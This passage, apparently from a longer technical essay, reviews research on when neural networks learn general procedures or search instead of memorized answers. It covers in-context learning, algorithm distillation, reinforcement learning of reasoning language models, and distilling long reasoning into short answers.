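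With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that recalls them, and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of adding training examples per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples made the transformer more like the recalling predictor, while above it they made it more like ridge regression, even though recalling the training tasks would have given a lower training loss.

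The transformer beat a recalling predictor whose stored tasks Raventós and colleagues had blurred by the best possible amount, so it hadn't simply stored a blurred version of its training tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is surprisingly slow because the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

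### In-context learning can fade

A network that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, so the network could copy their label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the label.

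Singh and colleagues tested which method the network was using by giving two characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that only the context could help. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined as training went on, while accuracy on a test that required memory slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't have noticed the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, while an earlier study of the same setting had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy on the context test peaked.

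Variety slowed the decline of in-context learning. With the total held at 256,000 labelled images, training on 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved it much better than training on 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Making some characters moderately more common than others also delayed the decline, but with a very strong skew the network memorized from the start. A penalty on large weights removed the decline over the period tested, though the network then memorized very little.

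It isn't obvious why training should favor memory when copying from the context already solves the task. Singh and colleagues suggest that memory has a slight advantage because a transformer's attention never picks out the matching image perfectly. They also found that wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, a sign that the two methods compete for space in the network. They didn't test large language models. Natural language has a huge number of rare words, which should delay any loss of in-context learning.

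### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade between fit and complexity. They treat a network's output as a blend of a memorizing predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalizing one. The log odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\big(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}}\big)-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

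N is the number of training steps, L is each predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is the predictor's complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate from the compressed size of its code and data. They fit α, β and γ to the network's behaviour.

Early in training the second term dominates, so the network prefers the generalizing predictor, which is simpler. The memorizing predictor fits the training tasks better, and this advantage grows with N until it outweighs the extra complexity. The switch comes when η = 0:

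$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\big(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}}\big)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More training tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex and bring the two predictors' losses closer together. Both changes increase the fraction, and the exponent magnifies the increase. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction would make the switch happen four times as late.

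With three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers very well in regression, image-like classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. It also fits the finding that larger networks memorize more, because β falls as the network gets wider. But two strategies explain nearly all the behaviour in these simple settings, and a language model probably has many more.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with very many tasks. In the urn task, even networks trained on a high variety of tasks slowly moved towards memorizing, which suggests that the threshold partly depends on when training stops. Raventós and colleagues, however, had trained a small regression model four times longer and found the threshold unchanged. The two results come from different problems, and Wurgaft and colleagues accept that the switch to memorizing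 may never happen if the predictors are similar enough. Enough variety can therefore make the general procedure last for any realistic length of training.

The formula partly supports the idea that training favours short descriptions, but here that preference only delays memorizing. A network with enough capacity and training but too few tasks eventually switches from the simpler method to memorizing.

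### Longer memories

Algorithm distillation needs several episodes of history, so long tasks take a lot of computation with a transformer, whose attention compares every step with every earlier one. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. They tested both on four simulated robots with hidden goals. Mamba scored higher on all four, slightly on two and by more on a pushing task and a four-legged walker.

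Ma and colleagues added a second transformer that compresses older history into a fixed number of memory slots. They tested the model on a slot-machine problem with an interruption: 50 pulls, then meaningless steps without reward, then 50 more pulls on the same machine. An ordinary transformer with a short history lost what it had learned before the interruption and had to explore again. One with a long history handled interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. The version with compressed memory matched the source algorithm at all these lengths.

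### Where adaptation fails

A better memory can't supply behaviour that the training histories lack. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reviews tasks in which the agent must also keep some cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. Earlier distilled agents rarely reached the goal in a driving task, and in two running tasks with hidden speed limits their total reward stayed below zero in every episode. The learners that produced the training histories had trained under one fixed budget, so the histories didn't show how to explore at low cost or what to do when little of the budget was left.

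Kwon and colleagues therefore wrote a teacher that explores according to its remaining budget, then hands over to an expert once it has found the first reward or cost. Training on recordings of this teacher under many budgets instead of one gave higher reward and lower cost in two of the five environments. So variety in a task's conditions, such as its budget, can matter as well as variety in the tasks.

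New teammates are a much harder test. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithm distillation in a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The training histories came from learners paired with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning, while the test teammates followed hand-written rules. Algorithm distillation averaged 8.1 points with the new teammates, and a random agent averaged 7.4. When the kitchens were new as well, algorithm distillation scored 2.6 and the random agent 8.0.

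Even these averages overstate the distilled agent's ability. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable teammates could cook alone, so even a random partner scored between 35 and 40 with them. With the least helpful teammates in one large kitchen, the distilled agent scored −18, while the random agent scored 0. The distilled agent also didn't improve from episode to episode. Longer histories didn't consistently help, and larger models, recurrent memory and a different training objective helped little.

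Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer what a partner is doing. Too little variety in training may also cause the failures, because 80 teammates is far fewer than the 1,212 tasks used to train one of the best key-and-door agents. The change from trained to hand-written teammates probably doesn't fully explain the failures, since Jing and colleagues report similar ones with new trained teammates.

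An agent can also fail when its task changes while it is acting. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) point out that earlier experience may then become misleading, and may become useful again if the old conditions return. Training only on histories of unchanging tasks gives a transformer no incentive to learn to discount old rewards, so if the goal moves, it may keep returning to the old location. Tests on new but unchanging tasks can't detect this weakness, so Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly agents recover after a change.

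### Adding a world model and a planner

Algorithm distillation also copies its teacher's inefficiency. Reinforcement learners usually change their policies in small steps, so they may repeat a poor action many times after finding a better one. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, tackle this by also training the transformer to predict the next observation, the immediate reward and the total reward still to come, given the history and a proposed action. These predictions adapt to a new task through the history, just as the actions do.

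At each decision, the agent samples several actions from its imitation of the learner and predicts the result of each. It extends these into longer sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and repeats. It then takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. This method achieved the best results to date on two robot-arm benchmarks, with significantly fewer trials in the environment than competing methods. When rewards were frequent, comparing single actions worked about as well as planning longer sequences.

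This agent searches at runtime, but the search isn't learned, because a programmer wrote the loop that compares the sequences. The network supplies the candidate sequences and an adaptable world model. Two related systems have the same split between learned and hand-written parts. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) uses recent history to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, partly to avoid copying poor behaviour. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) adjusts a world model to an object's physics from a short clip of a robot handling it, then uses the model to optimize a sequence of actions.

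Kwon and colleagues added a much lighter form of runtime evaluation. Their network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the agent becomes less likely to choose costly ones if it went over budget in earlier episodes. This lowered the average cost in all five environments but also the final reward in four. Because the network predicts only one step ahead, it can't detect an action that leads to trouble later.

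### What carries over to search

These experiments show that varied tasks can lead training to produce a general procedure instead of stored answers, which is one step in Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks lead to search. They don't support the further step, that the procedure will be search.

The regression formulas show why that step needs its own evidence. The recalling predictor holds thousands of candidates, scores each against the examples and favours the best, which looks rather like search. Ridge regression calculates its answer directly. Variety therefore moved the transformers from behaviour that resembles a comparison of stored candidates to behaviour that needs no comparison at all. (The match is in their outputs, so it doesn't establish how they calculate them.)

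Runtime compute is another difference. The same transformer can imitate either predictor in one forward pass, so it needed no extra layers to switch to the general procedure. A network that lacks the serial depth search needs may learn only broader heuristics when trained on more varied tasks.

The Sokoban agent's shrinking benefit from thinking steps only loosely resembles the fading of in-context learning, and it is not a clear example of long training replacing search with stored answers. Singh and colleagues' networks got worse at using new labels, whereas the Sokoban agent kept getting better at medium levels as its benefit from thinking steps shrank.

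Sokoban would allow a more direct test of whether variety produces planning. Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels but measured only behaviour. Researchers could train agents on different numbers of levels, from a thousand to a million, then use the probes and interventions developed since to see which agents form plans and act on them.

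## Language models trained to reason before they answer

A language model can get more runtime compute by writing reasoning tokens before its answer, whereas the Sokoban agent had to walk in circles before a push. Rewards can teach the model to write more or fewer of these tokens.

### Rewarding only the answer

The first well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained while developing the model presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), fixed rules determined the rewards. One rule checked the answer, for example by running the model's code, and another checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. Neither rule assessed the reasoning itself or its length.

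For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and training compares them with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the advantage of answer i as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where r is the reward (1 if correct, 0 if not), r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely, including any detours and second thoughts. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

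*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that R1-Zero's answers grew longer on average as its scores rose. The model also began to reconsider what it had written, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through several further stages of training, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

### When length is free and when it isn't

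Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem at once, and each thousand reasoning tokens halves the distance between its present chance and a ceiling of 90%. With L thousand tokens and a penalty of λ per thousand, its expected reward is

$$0.9-0.6\times 2^{-L}-\lambda L$$

| Reasoning tokens | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 per thousand | Penalty of 0.10 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
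| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.650 | **0.550** |
| 3,000 | 0.825 | **0.675** | 0.525 |
| 4,000 | 0.863 | 0.663 | 0.463 |
| 8,000 | 0.898 | 0.498 | 0.098 |

Without a penalty, more reasoning always increases the reward slightly. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the best length is 3,000 tokens, and with 0.10 it is 2,000. The best length also depends on the problem. If the model answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time without reasoning and 99% of the time with a thousand tokens, either penalty favours answering at once. If a problem needs 20,000 tokens before the model has any chance, a penalty of 0.05 per thousand cancels the whole reward for a correct answer, so training would teach the model to give up immediately.

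Normalizing rewards within a group of answers can give even a tiny length penalty a large effect. If two correct answers have 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.001 per thousand tokens, their rewards are 0.999 and 0.997. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of about +1 and −1, the same as with a penalty of 0.05. When a model already solves a problem every time, the rewards for its answers differ only because of length, so training strongly favors the shorter ones.

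Developers cap the length of answers during training, and an answer that the cap cuts off earns no reward, however good its reasoning. Training doesn't simply lengthen answers until they reach the cap, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for two attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Light-R1's answers settled at about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000, and DAPO's settled at about 5,000 under a cap of 16,000.

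The token cap used in training can determine whether a model learns to write more or less. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models with the reasoning models they were trained from. ProRL v2, trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens, learned to fit its work within that limit. Polaris-1.7B, trained with a long cap, learned to write more and ran out of tokens more often than it had before this training, even when allowed as many tokens as in training.

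Responses get longer during training when additional steps help, but some tasks don't need them. *Rank-R1* (2025) found no noticeable growth in length when similar training taught models to rank documents. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly, in an attempt to get more sophisticated reasoning about images, made answers much longer but left accuracy about the same.

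### What extra reasoning buys

Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model given extra compute at runtime could outperform one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time. Measurements from 2026 show more clearly how much the benefit depends on the task.

These models are weak at interpreting images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic questions. Perhaps the network misses the steam when it first processes the image, and reasoning in text can't recover it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) let models crop and zoom into images,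 but many failures of intuitive visual reasoning remained. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

For some tasks, reasoning may contribute little to the benefit attributed to it. In *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, Lee (2026) examined five models that write out reasoning before matching images, videos and text. The models performed almost as well without the reasoning, and better with a short text supplied in its place than with their own reasoning. Lee concludes that the benefit came mostly from how developers trained the models.

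Robots make the price of reasoning easy to see, because the robot has to wait. Dao, Ganai and colleagues (2026), in *DIRECT*, tested language models that break an instruction such as "sort these books" into steps for a robot arm. They compared versions with little or no reasoning to versions that reason at length, then trained a small router to choose between the two for each task:

| Planner | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning | Router's choice |
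|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 27.2% in 2.1 s | 46.1% in 24.1 s | 44.7% in 17.0 s |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6% in 1.9 s | 48.3% in 120.8 s | 47.5% in 81.7 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2% in 1.9 s | 64.2% in 15.9 s | 64.8% in 8.5 s |
| Gemini-ER 1.6 | 62.9% in 2.3 s | 62.6% in 7.0 s | 63.9% in 4.7 s |

Reasoning helped most when the instruction left physical, spatial or semantic constraints unstated. But on 44% of tasks, the quick version of Qwen did at least as well as the slow one and took less than 2% of the time. The two Gemini planners gained little or nothing from reasoning. They may already do in a forward pass what the weaker models have to write out, or their remaining failures may have little to do with reasoning.

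The router takes at most 50 milliseconds to predict each planner's success and delay from the scene and the instruction. It is an amortized policy for deciding when to use more runtime compute, and it serves the same purpose as the rule that weighs the value of search against lost time. On a real robot arm, it matched or exceeded the stronger planner's success rate with up to 65% less delay on average.

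More reasoning can also lower accuracy. With the two Gemini planners, the router scored slightly higher than either fixed choice, which could only happen if long reasoning did worse on some tasks. The margins are small, and Dao and colleagues report the best of many router designs, so chance may account for part of them. Long reasoning can also hurt when tokens are limited. Yang found that one model finished 98% of its answers within 2,000 tokens before reinforcement learning and only 65% afterwards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that too much effort "can degrade answer quality" because the model keeps reasoning after it has run out of evidence. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes this warning and adds two small tests of one model, which got full marks at every effort level but took a third to a half longer at the highest level than at the lowest.

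### Search trees in written reasoning

A long chain of reasoning often looks like a search, in which the model proposes a move, works through a reply, and then considers a different move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this apparent search to choose their moves. They used a game in which two players place pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board and try to get four in a row. The game is much less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorized good play.

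Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against each other. Full reasoning was available for fourteen of them, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 convert each of the 9,696 pieces of reasoning from these fourteen models into a tree of the moves explicitly considered in it. On a sample of 140, GPT-5's tree matched a human reader's exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the others were off by a single move.

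Models that considered more moves won more often. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort. The benefit came from breadth. Depth didn't help predict a model's win rate once Chen and colleagues accounted for how many first moves it considered. A model's deepest line averaged only 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated four to six for people. In the sample that the human reader checked, the models had considered about 800 first moves but fewer than 200 replies to them.

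Chen and colleagues then fitted formulas for how the models chose among the moves in their trees. A simple function h scores a position by counting pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two, three or four. When the opponent moves next, the value of a position s is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s')$$

where s′ runs over the replies in the tree. When the model itself moves next, a maximum replaces the minimum, and a position with no replies in the tree has the value h(s). With γ = 1, only the ends of the lines count. With γ = 0, the formula ignores every reply.

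Suppose move A scores 5 before the opponent replies, but the best reply cuts this to 1. Move B scores 3, and the best reply cuts this to 2. A player with γ = 0 picks A, and one with γ above two thirds picks B. For all 13 models with enough data, the best-fitting γ was close to zero. When the two extreme formulas predicted different moves, the formula that ignored replies was right 1,236 times and the formula that used the whole tree was right 512 times. The whole-tree formula had predicted moves better in earlier work on people playing the same game.

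Chen and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the choice of move by deleting parts of it and having each of three models choose again. When they deleted only the final decision, the move almost never changed. When they also deleted all discussion of the chosen move, the move changed in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models. When they restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects, it changed in fewer than 5% of turns, and restoring the deeper analysis made hardly any further difference.

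The deletion test has a weakness, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Restoring that paragraph would also restore the effect of the deeper analysis. But the fitted formulas don't depend on the deletion test, and they support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often gets them wrong.

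These models do search by the definition used here, because they generate several moves, evaluate them and choose one. Their search is mostly one move deep, much like that of the chess transformers that score every legal move. But the language models learned to produce the comparison themselves, whereas a programmer wrote the loop for the chess transformers. The language models' choices also depend a good deal on stored knowledge. In models that named only a few candidates, the choice could largely be predicted from which moves they had named.

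### Backtracking and checking

The board game may understate what reasoning does elsewhere. In mathematics, a model can drop a method that has failed and try another, or check a result before giving it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem with two overlapping families of solutions. The base model missed the overlap, while the model trained by reinforcement learning checked for it and got the right answer. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

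Counting reflective words is a poor way to measure checking, because many of them may show only hesitation. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to insert reflective words into the base model's answers, but this didn't reproduce the benefit of training. In a small training run by Yang, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common, but accuracy didn't change on problems that the model finished both before and after training.

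Zhang and colleagues got much further by letting the base model write but using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 10.0% on a single try, the trained model 19.3% and the hybrid 18.4%. The hybrid's answers were also almost as long as the trained model's. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain.

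Training therefore seems to have taught the model a modest number of choices about how to begin and where to go next, and these choices redirect everything that follows. The model makes each choice in a single forward pass, so the choices resemble the move probabilities that guide AlphaZero's search. In both cases, a stored policy steers computation at runtime.

### New ability or easier sampling?

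If a checker is available at runtime, a developer can sample many answers from a base model and keep a correct one. Reinforcement learning on checked answers may amortize that search by making the model likely to produce on its first try an answer it used to find once in a hundred tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute over whether the training does anything more.

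They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and that training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one try at each problem, the trained model solves 45% on average, compared with 15.5% for the base model. With 256 tries at each, the base model solves about 96% on average, compared with 50% for the trained model.

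Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models led on the first try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. The base version of one 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead after 128 tries on a set of mathematics problems. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. When the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the questions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the smaller model's score at every number of tries.

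Yang reached a similar conclusion with models that could already reason at length, by splitting the gain on a single try into three parts:

$$\Delta\text{pass@1}=\text{finishing}+\text{reliability}+\text{reach}$$

Finishing means answering before the tokens run out, and reliability means being right more often after finishing. Reach counts the problems that the trained model solves and the original model gets wrong in all eight tries, minus the problems for which the reverse is true. With 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the models had enough tokens, the gain came mostly from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled new answers or read the reasoning.

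The best evidence on the other side comes from an artificial string-replacement task in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers taught a transformer rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the known rules took too many steps to fit within that limit. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries each. After training with rewards, the model reliably solved such problems with 16 tries.

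The model did this by inventing valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts overtook the single steps after roughly 12,500 rounds of training, and the model reused them on later problems. Imitating the base model's successful answers worked less well, because those answers often contained invalid steps that the model then copied. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it can discourage steps that are more common in wrong answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result from training the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. In both cases, training turned several written steps into one stored step, so the new ability was itself a kind of amortization.

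*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence: 13 internal features related to reasoning that weren't noticeably active early in reinforcement learning but were by the end. However, a model can develop new features without becoming able to solve new problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a base model can already solve a problem. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct decisions. If the base model makes each with probability 0.5, it will succeed about once in a million tries. If training raises each probability to 0.95, it will succeed 36% of the time. One could call this sharpening, since every step was already likely, but in practice the model can do something it couldn't do before.

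Training can only achieve this if some of the model's attempts earn a reward. Under the group formula, a problem with no correct answers gives no signal. To address this, Cai and colleagues added a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it the teacher's reasoning for about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Since a teacher supplied some of the reasoning, this agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. Abdulsalam and colleagues needed no teacher, but 60% of their training problems were easy enough to solve with the known rules. Easier problems had helped the graph networks look further ahead in the same way.

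The evidence for mere sharpening is stronger for the usual training on public mathematics problems, but not uniform. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model whose success rate within 256 tries rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call the effect sharpening, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. All of these comparisons used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they leave open how much reinforcement learning adds to much larger ones.

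## Training language models to answer without written reasoning

A reasoning model has to write out its reasoning again each time it is given a similar question. A developer can instead spend a lot of compute once to generate long reasoning, then use it to train a model that answers briefly, much as AlphaZero's training uses the results of search to improve the moves its network suggests before searching. How much of the benefit of reasoning the trained model keeps depends mostly on the task.

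### Fine-tuning on shortened solutions

The simplest method is to take a strong model's written solutions, shorten them, and train a smaller model to reproduce the short versions. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of shortening, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. Some methods delete words or whole steps. Others use a second model to rewrite the solution, changing anything from a few redundant words to the entire structure.

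On mathematics, accuracy fell steadily as the rewriting moved further from the original steps. On general and scientific questions, heavy rewriting did at least as well as light trimming. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because a mathematical solution depends on exact intermediate results, while a general question usually has many acceptable lines of argument. Deleting words hurt performance for the same reason. Two methods that used statistical measures of surprise and uncertainty to choose which words to delete removed about 30% of the mathematical symbols, while a third method removed only 15% and did better. When the researchers stopped the first two from deleting symbols, most of the difference disappeared.

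Short training examples don't guarantee short answers. Student models trained on compressed versions of very long solutions still wrote long answers, so a developer who counts only the training tokens will overestimate how many tokens the compression saves. Phrases such as "let me check" marked about 30% of the steps in those long solutions, but deleting these steps worked no better than choosing steps to delete without regard to those phrases.

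### Learning short answers from long ones

In *PaceReasoner*, Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the written reasoning almost entirely. Their model answers each question 15 times, sometimes with long reasoning and sometimes directly. Training rewards answers that agree with the majority, so nobody has to provide correct ones. As training goes on, the majority among the long responses counts for more. Another reward keeps the two modes in balance, so that the model practises answering directly while still producing long responses to copy answers from.

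The table gives accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column is the trained short mode's gain over the original short mode, as a share of the gap between the original short mode and the trained long mode.

| Test | Short, before | Short, after | Long, after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 25.8% | 80.2% | 80.8% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 11.6% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 100% |
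| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 31.6% | 39.8% | 77.2% | 18% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 30.9% | 39.1% | 93.7% | 13% |

After training, the short mode used 24 reasoning tokens on average and the long mode 221.

The low starting scores in the top two rows make the recovery look more impressive than it is. The original model often wrote hundreds of tokens even when told to answer directly, so those scores probably reflect trouble with the format as well as the questions. Qwen's own released version of the model, with reasoning switched off, scores 76.7% on the common-sense test and 37.8% on the science test. In arithmetic, the trained short mode does much better than the released version, which scores only 18.4%, but still solves fewer than half as many problems as the long mode.

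The model trained on the test questions without their correct answers, so it could have memorized the majority's answers. To check, Jia and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. The short mode kept 91% of its improvement on the science questions and 63% on the competition problems, which suggests that most of what it learned was more general than memorized answers.

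### Distillation only on solved problems

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers that were already good enough. Once the model solves a problem every time, comparing its answers gives no signal to keep the solution short. Harder problems go on changing the shared weights, and the longer style spreads. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, measure the effect on a fixed set of easy problems:

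$$\text{tax}=\frac{L-L^*}{L^*}$$

L is the current average length of the model's answers, and L* is the shortest average length during ordinary training while the model solved these problems reliably. After 400 training steps on a mixture of mathematics problems, the tax was 40–45%, depending on which easy problems were counted. Training only on hard problems raised it to 50–58%. The longer answers contained more reflective words and more repeated phrases.

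The remedy adjusts training to each problem's difficulty. Reinforcement learning continues as usual on problems where the model fails some of its attempts. Once the model solves a problem reliably, training switches to distillation from a running average of the model's own earlier weights, which tends to preserve the briefer style. This cut the tax from 19.0% to −3.7% on single questions and from 31.4% to 13.7% on tasks requiring many actions, with average accuracy as good or better. A negative tax means that answers became shorter than the reference. The method saves tokens but still allows long exploration where the model needs it, so it doesn't test whether the model could manage with no reasoning.

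### Skills written once and reused

Reasoning can also move into a document that the model reads before each task. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, collected records of a model attempting 35 to 50 training tasks in each of four areas. They gave each collection to a coding agent, which looked for recurring mistakes and wrote 40 to 130 lines of advice. The model then read this "skill" with its instructions and acted without reasoning tokens. For GPT-5.4-mini, success rates on new tasks were:

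| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning | Skill, no reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 56.7% | 71.3% | 78.7% | all, and more |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 68% |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 45.0% | 33.3% | 55% |
| Retail support | 32.5% | 35.0% | 40.8% | all, and more |

With the skill, the model wrote about a fifth to a third as many tokens as with reasoning. One household task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without the skill, the model never cooled the tomato, then looked around twenty times in a row until it ran out of steps. The skill included instructions to use an explicit cooling command for "cool" and to break out of repeated actions that change nothing. With these instructions, the model finished the task.

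The retail result means little as a percentage, because the original gap was only one task in 40. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, did slightly worse on retail with a skill than without one. The coding agent ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, so some of the benefit may come from Claude's judgement rather than from the records. But the pattern in the other rows makes sense, because household commands work the same way every time, whereas a telecom fault depends on one customer's line, plan and settings, and a spreadsheet can have its own logic.

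Each skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44 to write. The telecom skill saved 1,546 output tokens per conversation, so at $5 per million tokens it would recover its cost after about 320 conversations, far sooner than a tenfold increase in training usually does.

### "A" or "an"

How far such training can go depends on what a model can work out before it writes anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and forms a representation of "Austin" that causes it to write that word later. If it would write "is" next whatever the capital, it meets only the forward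 condition.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest still wrote "a" every time, the middle two sometimes wrote "an", and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

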